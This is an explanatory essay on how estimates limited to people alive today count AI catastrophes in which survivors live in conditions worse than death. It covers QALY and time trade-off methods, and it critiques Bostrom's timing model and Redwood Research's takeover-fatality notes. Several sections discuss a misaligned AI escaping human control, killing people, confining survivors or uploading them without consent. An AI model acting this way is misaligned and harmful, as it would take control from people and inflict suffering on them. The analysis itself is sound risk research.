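# Outcomes worse than death from AI for people alive today, and how person-affecting estimates count them

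## What do estimates limited to people alive today count?

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often try to estimate how much harm a disaster would do. In many of their estimates, most of the harm is the loss of future generations who would never live if humanity died out. Other estimates count only what the eight billion or so people alive now could gain or lose from AI. Most of these treat the death of everyone as the worst possible result, but an AI disaster could also leave people alive in conditions so bad and so lasting that dying at the outset would have been better for them.

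A continued life of that kind is a *worse-than-death outcome*, meaning that living it is worse for the person than dying at its start would have been. Here, *bad survival* means an AI catastrophe in which people alive today live on in such a state.

Bad survival could result from misaligned AI or from the people who control AI. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones its makers or users intended. If a misaligned system became too capable for anyone to correct or switch off, what happened to people would depend on its goals. Bad survival could also result from an AI that does what its owners ask, if those owners are a tyrant or a small group that no one can restrain.

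### Life-years, QALYs and DALYs

Comparing a death with a ruined life, or a malaria net with a piece of safety research, requires a common unit. The simplest is the life-year, one year of one person's life. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) uses it to estimate how much life people alive at the time would lose to extinction. The average person was then 38, worldwide life expectancy was 70.5 and the population was 7.6 billion. If everyone had died then, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. The method is naive, as Lewis acknowledges, because someone who has reached 38 has already survived the dangers of childhood and can expect to live beyond 70.5. But this error is small compared with the uncertainty about how likely extinction is.

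Counting life-years gives a year in good health and a year in constant pain the same value. Health economists correct for this with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies each year by a weight of 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. In the worked example from the York Health Economics Consortium's *Quality-Adjusted Life Year (QALY)* (2016), a patient lives ten years at a weight of 0.8 and then five at 0.5, so the fifteen years count as 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 QALYs. NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to pay for, has used QALYs to inform more than 1,500 recommendations since March 2000, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office.

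One disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost, so a good health programme gains QALYs and averts DALYs. WHO's *Global burden of disease* adds together the years lost to early death and the years lost to living in less than full health. Suppose someone lives ten years with an illness that takes away three tenths of the value of each year, and then dies twenty years early. The burden is 3 + 20 = 23 DALYs.

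Zero on the QALY scale is the *neutral point*, the level of welfare at which another year of life is neither good nor bad for the person. Being dead also scores zero, because a dead person has no welfare. Estimates therefore count a death as the good years lost, in line with the usual account that death is bad for the person who dies because of what it takes away. The loss is larger for a child than for a 90-year-old, and smaller if the years ahead would have been hard.

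Lewis noted that people who reject the deprivation account of why death is bad may discount the benefit of preventing it. One reader of his estimate objected that the average human life may not be good at all, in which case adding years to it gains nothing. Lewis responded by citing the 2014 wave of the World Values Survey, an international poll. Egypt was the only country surveyed where fewer than half of respondents called themselves happy or very happy, although data were missing for many poorer countries. The reader was not persuaded, arguing that evolution may have led people to overrate their own lives.

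If an estimate counts good years and no year can score below zero, no future can score lower than dying today. Someone who survives a catastrophe and spends forty years in misery is then counted as no worse off than someone who died. If all survivors get the same positive weight, she is counted as better off than the dead. Negative weights, which health economists sometimes use, would allow a future to score lower than death.

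### Which people count

The usual reason for counting only people alive today is a *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Creating happy people is therefore not in itself a gain. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) gives the example of Linda, who would have lived a happy life if Lucia and Leo had had a child together, but they never meet. On a person-affecting view, nobody has lost anything, because Linda never exists. An impersonal view adds up welfare no matter whose it is, so on that view the outcome is worse because it contains one fewer happy life.

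Whether an estimate counts future people can decide where money goes. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500. A malaria charity could use it to save a child, who would go on to live seventy good years. A charity that works against nuclear catastrophe could use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. The donor thinks survival would bring a hundred quadrillion good lives of seventy years each, so the expected gain is ten lives, or 700 years. On an impersonal view, which counts all these lives, the second gift does ten times as much good. Thornley quotes Jan Narveson's summary of the person-affecting attitude, that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On a person-affecting view, the malaria gift does more good, because nearly all of the 700 years belong to people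 who might never exist.

Holders of person-affecting views disagree about which people count. Presentism counts only people who exist now. Lewis worked through one consequence of this, that protection bought later is worth less. Judged from 2018, spending a billion dollars in 2028 to protect against extinction does less good than spending it immediately, because some of the people alive in 2018 will have died by 2028 and those born since 2018 don't count.

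Presentism also has trouble with a bomb on a thousand-year timer, since all of its victims are unborn. Under necessitarianism, people who will exist whatever we do also count, so planting the bomb does harm.

McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981) explains that who a person is depends on when their parents conceived them, and that any large social policy changes the timing of many conceptions. After several generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without the policy. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* makes the same point about a policy on carbon emissions. Building very powerful AI, or delaying it for ten years, would disrupt ordinary life at least as much as a carbon policy. Few people conceived much after such a decision would exist whichever way it went, so presentists and necessitarians count nearly the same people. Some philosophers avoid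 this result by treating whoever comes to exist in one outcome as the counterpart of whoever comes to exist in another. Thornley calls such views wide, and they would count many children who have not yet been conceived.

A separate dispute is about creating new lives. The *asymmetry* is the claim that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is not good. Narveson (1967) gave an early argument for it in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. He argued that a couple have a duty not to have a child if they know it would have a painful hereditary disease all its life, but no duty to have a child they know would be happy. His reason is partly logical: a duty to make people as happy as possible can only be broken towards somebody. Parents who have a miserable child cause that child to suffer, but nobody is deprived if a happy child never exists.

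McMahan named the asymmetry and doubted that Narveson could hold both halves of it. If coming into existence can neither benefit nor harm a child, as Narveson held, then it cannot harm the miserable child either. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, proposes instead that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing. He compares procreation with promising, where we have reason to keep the promises we make, but not to make more promises so that we can keep them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this more plausible than earlier accounts, but they also say that an adequate theoretical defence of the asymmetry has been hard to give.

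The asymmetry, on which miserable new lives count against an outcome but happy ones don't count in its favor, stays popular because of cases like Thornley's Nikita, who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If new people count for nothing either way, Nikita acts wrongly, and many find that implausible. But Karnofsky describes a problem with the asymmetry in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*. Every new life has some chance of being dreadful, so if happy lives count for nothing, adding people can only make the future worse in expectation, and human extinction starts to look like a great good. An estimate limited to people alive today avoids that conclusion only by leaving out the misery of future people along with their happiness.

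None of this affects whether people already alive count. Presentists count them because they exist now, and necessitarians count them because no choice made today can make them never have existed. The asymmetry is about creating lives, and DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* points out that it does not imply that relieving suffering takes priority over increasing happiness among people who exist. The question of whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing does not arise either, because bad survival and early death are a longer and a shorter life of the same person.

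So concern about bad survival requires neither longtermism, the view that we ought to focus on influencing the long-term future, nor a person-affecting view. Thornley argues against all person-affecting views, using imagined cases in which one person splits into two, but the impersonal views he prefers also count living people, along with a great many others. Someone who holds an impersonal view may still leave the far future out of a calculation, for instance because they doubt that anyone can predict effects so far ahead. They are then using *near-termist accounting*, which means estimating the value of an action from its effects on those alive now or soon.

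Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) treats the interests of existing people as one perspective among several and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. Karnofsky is torn about whether extra lives count, but he thinks the risks from advanced AI are large and neglected enough to deserve attention even on modest assumptions about how many people they affect.

### Bad survival and s-risk

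Most research on AI and extreme suffering concerns *s-risks*, or suffering risks, which are larger in scale than bad survival and differ in who suffers and when. DiGiovanni, following Althaus and Gloor, defines an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". The usual case for working on s-risks has longtermism as its first premise.

If all eight billion people alive today spent fifty years in misery, the total would be 400 billion years of suffering, more than the 247 billion years of life in Lewis's extinction calculation. Thornley's donor hopes for a future with a hundred quadrillion lives of seventy years each. If one in a thousand of those lives were miserable, that future would contain more than 17,000 times as much suffering. So a catastrophe can be as bad as anything in human history and still be far too small to count as an s-risk.

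Most victims of an s-risk would be beings who do not exist yet, and many of them may be digital minds, computer programs that might be conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer, but people alive today clearly can. Many s-risk scenarios also take place after humans or their machines have settled space, whereas bad survival has to begin within the lifetimes of people now living. It could last far longer than a normal lifetime if AI made it possible to prolong life.

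The same event can be both bad survival and an s-risk. A tyranny that starts with the present population and spreads across the galaxy would be bad survival at its beginning and an s-risk in its full extent. A dictator who kept ten thousand prisoners in torment for a century would bring about bad survival, but not suffering on an astronomical scale. A presentist would count the prisoners' suffering in full but would not count the suffering of digital minds a thousand years from now. Someone who accepts the asymmetry would count both, and the digital minds could easily outweigh everyone now alive. An estimate of how likely s-risks are also provides little information about how likely today's people are to suffer.

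### What an estimate would need, and what it could change

Anyone who wants to add bad survival to an estimate has to decide how far below the neutral point a year of it lies, how many years it lasts, and how the total compares with the good years that death would take. The probability that AI kills everyone, *x*, and the probability that it leads to bad survival, *h*, need separate figures, because evidence about one may not bear on the other. Both can then be put into the calculation to see how the estimate changes.

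The decisions at stake are whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), when to build it, and what to fund. Bostrom addresses the first two by comparing the years of life people can expect with and without superintelligence. On funding, work on AI risk competes for money with global health and animal welfare, and a donor who cares only about people alive now still has to choose among them.

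Adding *h* may not affect all of these decisions in the same way. It weakens the case for building a dangerous system immediately, but it favours delay only if the delay makes bad survival less likely. Safety work that partly succeeds is a difficult case for a funder, because it lowers *x* but raises *h* if an AI that would have killed everyone instead keeps people alive and treats them terribly.

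## How do existing estimates treat survival after an AI catastrophe?

The main estimates limited to people alive today differ in their units, methods and conclusions, but in all of them the worst outcome for anyone is dying in the catastrophe. In several, no one survives. In the others, survivors either live as well as they would have without the catastrophe, or the quality of their lives isn't counted.

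### Counting life-years and lives

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis estimated the cost of saving some of the 247 billion life-years that extinction would destroy. Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a programme that would cost a billion dollars a year and remove one hundredth of the risk. In the model, the expected gain from one year of the programme is about 330,000 life-years. Dividing the cost by that gain gives about $3,000 per life-year, but Lewis used ranges for the uncertain inputs, and the cost per life-year becomes very high where the programme achieves little. The results run from $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is more than the best global health charities need to save a year of life, but less than rich countries' health services often pay. Lewis concluded that,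 on a person-affecting view, work against extinction is a good buy, though probably not the best one.

Lewis expected quality weights to change the result only modestly, since halving the value of every year saved would imply that the average person lives with a disability about as severe as blindness or major depression. These weights apply to the ordinary lives people keep if no catastrophe happens. The only catastrophe in the estimate is one in which everyone dies. Lewis mentioned that some people who escape extinction might enjoy extremely long and happy lives, which would make preventing it more valuable, but did not mention extremely long and miserable lives as a caveat.

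One reader of the estimate described an earlier model they had helped build, which worked in QALYs from the start. It put the loss from each death in 2050 at 25 QALYs, or 245 billion for a population of 9.8 billion, and arrived at a cost of about £2 per QALY. The reader had come to think that the true cost was at least ten to a hundred times higher. The model did not need negative weights, because it only distinguished between people who died and people who survived.

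A rough cost comparison from 2022 counted lives saved instead of years of life. It assumed that spending an extra $100 million a year for thirty years, $3 billion in total, would reduce the risk from AI by one hundredth. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people this century, this spending would save eight million lives in expectation, at $375 each. Malaria nets and similar programmes save a life for about $4,500. The same comparison estimated $1,000 per life for work on biological risks, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war, and $450 for animal welfare work that does as much good as saving one human life.

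At face value, AI safety is then twelve times as cost-effective as malaria nets, even if future people count for nothing. The comparison's author regarded the two as roughly level, since the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The $375 figure is also biased because it credits the programme with all eight billion people, although many would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century.

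Counting lives captures bad survival even less well than counting years does. If safety work only partly succeeds and an AI keeps people alive in misery, this method still counts each of them as saved for $375.

### Paying to avoid a risk of death

Governments often value lives by *willingness to pay*, the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

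Shulman and Thornley use this method in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They consider a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of such an event by at least a tenth of a percentage point. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $646 billion at the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life, $7 million, with the benefits discounted at 7% a year.

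About 80% of the life-years would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth buying even if later generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. With a larger reduction in risk, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

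In Jones's model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and spending that makes extinction less likely. She chooses the split that maximizes

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*) × *β* × *V*

where *u*(*c*) is the value of what she consumes now, *δ* is the remaining risk of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of her life, and *β* discounts the future. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over about a decade, money can remove at most half of it, and a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP, with no weight on future generations. If the risk is only 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%.

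Her future is worth either *V* or zero. Jones's formula for *u* falls below zero when consumption is low enough, so it could represent a life so poor that it is worse than death. But survivors in the model keep their whole income, so none of them become that poor.

Willingness-to-pay estimates would be hard to extend to people who survive but suffer badly. US agencies base the value they place on preventing a death mainly on the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs, and those wages reflect the risk of dying, not the risk of decades in torment. Shulman and Thornley come closest to the subject when they suggest placing a higher value on preventing deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, because such deaths would be especially unpleasant. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a similar premium for preventing deaths from cancer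 over fatal accidents, since dying of cancer tends to be worse. Such a premium would count the suffering before a death, but the calculation would still end when the person dies.

Shulman and Thornley and the 2022 comparison both take their 10% probability of an AI catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, who was estimating the risk of an *existential catastrophe*, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. An AI could do that while leaving billions of people alive, for instance by permanently taking power away from them. Yet the 2022 comparison uses the 10% as the chance that everyone dies, and Shulman and Thornley use it as the chance that at least five billion people die. Both calculations may therefore count some survivors as dead, and those survivors' lives could be anything from comfortable to terrible.

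### Bostrom's comparison of 40 years with 1,400

None of these calculations gives much weight to what people alive today could gain from superintelligence. For Bostrom, this gain is the main reason to build it. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model asks whether to launch immediately or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly life expectancy at birth minus the median age of the world's population. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and someone who faced that risk permanently would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability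 *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

On this model, a launch that is thirty times as likely to kill everyone as to succeed roughly breaks even. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average person's remaining life from 40 years to only 60, a launch would break even at a 33% chance of killing everyone.

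When critics on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI risk and related subjects, attacked the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that he did not mean to call such a risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy goes up for any risk below that level, and it leaves out a great deal, including how people feel about gambling with their lives. He also said he had picked the 1,400 figure somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

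A more general version of the model adjusts for quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now increases quality-adjusted life expectancy when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life before it, the threshold rises from about 97% to 98.6%. Bostrom stipulates that both quality weights are positive, and the formula makes no sense otherwise. If *q*₁ is −1 and *q*₀ is 1, the threshold is 103%, which would justify launching at any risk of death even though survivors could expect 1,400 years of misery. The error comes from dividing an inequality by a negative number without reversing it.

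In the model, everyone dies after a failed launch, so life after one has no quality weight. The weight *q*₁ describes life after a successful launch, so allowing it to be negative would not account for people who survive a failed launch in bad conditions.

The rest of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching immediately gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. After ten years, the risk is about 7%, but some 22% of the people have died, and the average is 1,023 years. Waiting a decade is therefore worse than launching immediately, but waiting a few months is slightly better than either.

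Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% and assumes that life after the launch is twice as good and that people are somewhat risk-averse. If the danger again falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20%, 8.4 years for 50% and 12.5 years for 80%. In a further version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to work on. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

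Every version counts the years people live before a fatal launch and adds nothing for the time after it. Each person scores zero if the launch fails immediately, and an average of 8.8 years if it fails after a ten-year wait. No combination of risk, delay and discounting can produce a total below zero.

The formula for risk aversion would not work for a negative total in any case. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so Bostrom assumes that additional years matter less to people the more years they already have. In the main version, a total of *X* discounted QALYs has a value proportional to *X* raised to the power 0.74. A negative number raised to that power is not a real number, just as the square root of −1 is not.

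As a check, Bostrom also runs the calculation with an exponential formula, given in the paper's appendix, which does work for totals below zero. With his settings, a total of −65 would count about 30% more heavily against an outcome than +65 would count for it. The formula could therefore weigh bad survival, but Bostrom applies it only to totals of zero or more.

### Survivors of a misaligned superintelligence

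Bostrom's models treat failure as death for everyone, but he does not believe that misalignment would necessarily kill everyone. In his conclusion, he points out that *x* is the probability of extinction. Since a misaligned superintelligence might well leave some people alive, the highest tolerable probability of creating one could be higher than the highest tolerable probability of extinction, and "plausibly as high as 100%" on the paper's assumptions. He adds in a footnote that *x* could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

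This remark depends on what the survivors' lives are like. Suppose that the system is certain to be misaligned and kills half of all people. That is roughly the share expected to die in an AI takeover according to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Bostrom cites here. Launching is then better than 40 more years of ordinary life only if the survivors average more than 80 years of equally good life. If they get the full 1,400 years, the average over everyone is 700, and launching looks far better than not launching. If they live out their normal 40 years, the average is 20, half of what people would have had without the launch. If they live in misery, the average is below zero, and it falls further the more survivors there are and the longer they live.

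So Bostrom's 100% figure holds only if an AI that has escaped human control and killed billions of people then gives the survivors far longer or far better lives than they have now. The usual reasons for expecting survivors don't support that assumption. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive might be enough for it to do so. But an AI with so weak a motive might still destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, and it would have no obvious reason to cure their ageing.

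One LessWrong commenter objected to the footnote for a different reason. If *x* can be the share of people who die, the simple model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought almost everyone would find the second option horrifying. Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores how gains and losses are distributed, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both assumed that the survivors would live well.

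### The missing fourth outcome

Another LessWrong commenter, cousin_it, thought the comparison leaves out an outcome. In the paper, people either live and die as they do now, gain very long lives, or are all killed by AI. A fourth possibility is that AI causes something much worse than everyone's death, for example by trapping many people in servitude they can never escape. The commenter expected this to be a typical result when alignment nearly succeeds, and worried most that powerful people would align AI to themselves and rule everyone else forever. A second critic similarly told Bostrom that he assumes early death is the worst possibility.

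One reader answered that the economic motive for servitude disappears once machines do everything better than people, though this would not stop a ruler who enjoyed cruelty. Another defended the omission of s-risks. Bostrom restricts the paper to "mundane" considerations and sets aside "arcane" ones, and this reader thought he had deliberately excluded s-risks as arcane. A third replied, "Fates worse than death are hardly arcane. They occur every day," and added that medicine able to cure all disease and ageing would also make it possible to inflict far worse fates than anyone can today.

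That last reply seems right about people alive today. Bostrom counts a consideration as mundane if most educated people would understand it and not find it outlandish, given the technology the paper assumes. Prison camps, torture and slavery easily meet this definition. His examples of arcane subjects include aliens, theology, infinite ethics, trade between superintelligences and digital minds with moral status. Some of these play a part in s-risk scenarios, so the defence has some force for s-risks in general, but much less for the case of a tyrant who uses AI to torment living people.

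Bostrom also treats tyranny as a mundane matter elsewhere in the paper. His list of ways a pause in AI development could go wrong includes coups, concentration of power, and a control apparatus that pushes the world in a totalitarian direction. His models leave out the possibility that launching superintelligence could lead to the same things. He says the models are schematic and don't support any particular policy on their own, and it is reasonable for a simple model to leave things out. But if a launch can end in something worse than death, the 97% threshold is too high, by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad that outcome is.

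A separate LessWrong post, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), says the paper's two biggest weaknesses are that it omits s-risks worse than extinction and that it takes too little account of how much people care about the survival of the human species, apart from their own and their families' lives. The post acknowledges that Bostrom might call both of these arcane, but suggests that the public would easily understand an s-risk described as the permanent and total victory of their political enemies.

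Other critics do not challenge Bostrom's treatment of death as the worst outcome. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and most of what people want beyond their own well-being. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. In his discussion of Bostrom, though, the apocalypse is one in which AI kills everyone, and someone could accept all his objections while still treating death as the worst outcome.

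### Survivors who count as dead

An estimate can also include worse-than-death outcomes without reporting them separately. Redwood Research estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over, using a broad definition of death. This definition covers anyone whom an AI changes without their informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as death or worse. It also covers people whom an AI turns into someone extremely different, for example by rewiring their brains so that they approve of it.

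The definition also covers *uploading*, which means scanning a person's brain and running it as a computer program. An uploaded person counts as alive if they would accept the upload on reflection, and as dead otherwise. They might not accept it, for example, because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterward.

This makes sense if the aim is to count how many people lose the life they had. But a person who dies instantly and a person who spends centuries as an unwilling upload each add one to the total. If someone uses that total as *x* in a calculation like Bostrom's, the calculation values both outcomes at zero. Redwood Research considers such changes to people unlikely, so these cases may account for only a small part of its figure. But even a small part could matter if each of these people loses many times more than someone who dies.

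Redwood Research notes in a separate footnote that people alive today could also suffer outcomes that are as bad as death or worse but don't count as death under its definition. It gives no number for these. Its estimate would therefore count some people in a worse-than-death state as dead and others as survivors, and readers can't work out from the published figures how many are in either group.

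## When is a life worse than death, and how is that measured?

An estimate that separates people who die from people who survive in misery needs a scale on which a year of life can score below zero. Health economists have had such a scale for half a century. *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) recounts that researchers in 1970 defined death as a complete loss of function, so nothing could score lower. Two years later, the health economist George Torrance and his colleagues suggested that some states of health might be worse than death and should have negative values.

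### Trading years of life for health

The standard way to find these values is *time trade-off*. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks a member of the public whether they would rather live in that state for ten years and then die, or live in full health for a shorter time and then die. The interviewer varies the number of healthy years until the two options seem equally good. If seven healthy years seem as good as ten years in the state, each year in the state is worth 7/10 = 0.7 of a healthy year.

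This question can't produce a negative score, because nobody can live fewer than zero healthy years. People who would rather die immediately than spend ten years in the state need a different one. In the 1990s, a British study called Measurement and Valuation of Health asked them to compare immediate death with a ten-year life that starts in the bad state and ends in full health. The worse the state, the more healthy years they want afterwards to make up for it. Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009), in *A uniform Time Trade Off method*, give the example of someone who finds six years in the state followed by four healthy years exactly as good as dying at once. Death scores zero, so the ten years must add up to zero as well. If *v* is the value of a year in the state,

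6 × *v* + 4 × 1 = 0, so *v* = −4/6 ≈ −0.67.

With *x* healthy years instead of four, the value is −*x*/(10 − *x*), which falls very quickly as the time in the bad state gets shorter. The British study varied the times in steps of three months, so the most extreme possible answer was that nine years and nine months of full health would only just make up for three months in the state, which gives −9.75/0.25 = −39.

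The lowest possible score depends on the size of the steps. Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, calculate that it would have been −9 with one-year steps and −119 with one-month steps. Someone who refused to accept the state for even an instant would be giving it a value of minus infinity.

A few scores this low can pull an average down sharply. If 39 people valued a state at 1 and one person valued it at −39, the mean would be zero. Researchers therefore rescaled the negative scores, often by replacing *v* with *v*/(1 − *v*). *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* uses this rule, which turns −39 into −0.975. This is the same as scoring the state at −*x*/10, so no score can fall below −1.

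Rescaling removes most of the difference between bad states and terrible ones. The −0.67 in the example becomes −0.4, −9 becomes −0.9, and −39 becomes −0.975. A respondent may judge one state more than four times as bad as another, yet the two get almost the same rescaled score. The rescaled scores are also no longer on the same scale as the positive ones, although health services add them together as if they were.

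Devlin and colleagues see no theoretical reason why values should stop at −1. They point out that people sometimes say it would have been better if a torture victim had never been born, even when the torture was brief. Richardson and Hawthorne, whom Tilling and colleagues cite, believed instead that nobody could experience a state as bad as −1, and they proposed a limit of −0.25. In 90% of the 369 time trade-off studies that Tilling and colleagues reviewed, the researchers assumed that every state was better than being dead, so they never had to choose a limit below zero.

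### Lead-time trade-off

*Lead-time trade-off* avoids the switch between two kinds of question by adding some years of good health at the start. Respondents compare a life of ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state with a life of *x* healthy years and nothing after. If the two seem equally good, then

10 + 10 × *v* = *x*, so *v* = (*x* − 10)/10.

Someone who settles on 14 healthy years values the state at 0.4, and someone who settles on 10 thinks it is as bad as being dead. Someone who settles on 7 would give up three healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so they value the state at −0.3.

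The method still has a lowest score, because respondents can only give up the healthy years they are offered. With ten lead years and ten years in the state, the lowest score is −1. Devlin and colleagues tried fifteen lead years with 109 people in South Yorkshire, which lowered the limit to −1.5. Anyone who gave up all fifteen then chose between immediate death and a life of twenty healthy years followed by five in the state. Devlin and colleagues scored the state at −4 for those who still preferred immediate death.

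Researchers can't just add lead years until nobody runs out of them. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) report in *Time trade-off* that a longer lead time lowers scores even for states that people consider better than being dead. They also describe states that people would accept for a while but not for ten years, so a single value per year may not fit every duration.

The current compromise is a composite method, in which interviewers begin with the ordinary question and turn to lead-time trade-off only if the respondent gives up all ten healthy years. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested it on 121 people in Rotterdam. The worst of their ten states had an average value of only −0.104, but many answers clustered at 0 and at −1. The average therefore doesn't show that some people gave up every year on offer and might have gone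 lower. In an earlier study where scores could go down to −2, 11% of respondents put the same state below −1.

### The lowest value in current use

Britain's NICE gets most of its quality weights from the EQ-5D questionnaire. In its five-level version, patients rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression on a scale from none to extreme. That makes 3,125 possible states. A *value set* converts each state into a number, based on trade-off interviews with members of the public.

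Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults with the composite method to produce the current UK value set (*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). NICE adopted the value set on 27 August 2026. Its lowest value, for a year with extreme problems in all five areas, is −0.567 (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, *EQ-5D population norms for England*, 2026). Forty such years would total about −23 QALYs, compared with zero for someone who dies at the start.

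The old UK value set, from the 1990s interviews, had a similar minimum of −0.594. But the 2018 value set for England, published in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, had a minimum of −0.285 and put only about 5% of states below zero, compared with more than a third in the old set. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), NICE did not adopt the English set because independent reviewers had concerns about its data and modelling. So for a few years the worst state appeared to be only about half as far below zero, mostly because of the methods used.

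When Cheng and colleagues applied the current values to a 2017 survey of people in private households in England, 1.2% of adults scored below zero. Each score reflects how a sample of the public, on average, rated a description of that person's health, so a score below zero does not mean that the person thinks their own life is worse than death.

The EQ-5D is also a poor guide to life under a tyrant or a hostile AI, because its five questions are about health. A physically healthy captive would lose points for anxiety and perhaps for being unable to do her usual activities, but not for the captivity itself, for humiliation, or for knowing that she will never be freed.

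Sampson and colleagues would remove being dead from these interviews. They argue that comparing treatments requires only the differences between states of health, and that researchers chose being dead as the zero of the scale more or less arbitrarily. The alternatives they suggest include the worst state imaginable and unconsciousness. Putting zero at the worst state imaginable might work for comparing treatments, but not for an estimate that includes bad survival. Dead people would still generate no QALYs, so every survivor would count as at least as well off as the dead. Unconsciousness would be a better zero here, because people could still value a year of torment below it.

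### Why DALYs cannot go below death

Global health organisations often use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which have no equivalent of a negative quality weight and so cannot count a life as worse than death. Each condition has a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as being dead. Someone who dies with forty healthy years ahead loses 40 DALYs. Someone who spends those forty years in a condition with a weight of 0.9 loses 36, and with the highest possible weight they lose 40, the same as if they had died.

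The arithmetic would work with a weight of 1.5, which would put the loss at 60 DALYs, but DALY weights stop at 1. A funder comparing work on AI with malaria nets should therefore measure both in QALYs if they want survival that is worse than death to count as such.

### Life satisfaction and the neutral point

Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. One point on this scale for one person for one year is a *WELLBY*, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. The scale has no negative numbers, but a year has negative value if the person's satisfaction is below the neutral point. If *W* is the person's satisfaction that year and *N* is the neutral point, the year is worth *W* − *N*.

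The value of saving a life depends heavily on the neutral point, *N*. In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, Dupret and Plant (2026) consider someone who would live for another thirty years at 7 out of 10. Saving this person's life is worth 60 WELLBYs if *N* is 5 and 150 if it is 2. For a miserable life, *N* can also determine whether the value is positive or negative. Forty years at 1 out of 10 are worth +40 WELLBYs if *N* is 0, −40 if it is 2, and −160 if it is 5.

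Both ends of this range have implications that are hard to accept. If the neutral point is 0, no life can be bad overall, even one of constant agony. If it is 5, prolonging the lives of the many people worldwide who report less than 5 harms them. Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effects on wellbeing, have collected surveys that asked people where they would put the neutral point.

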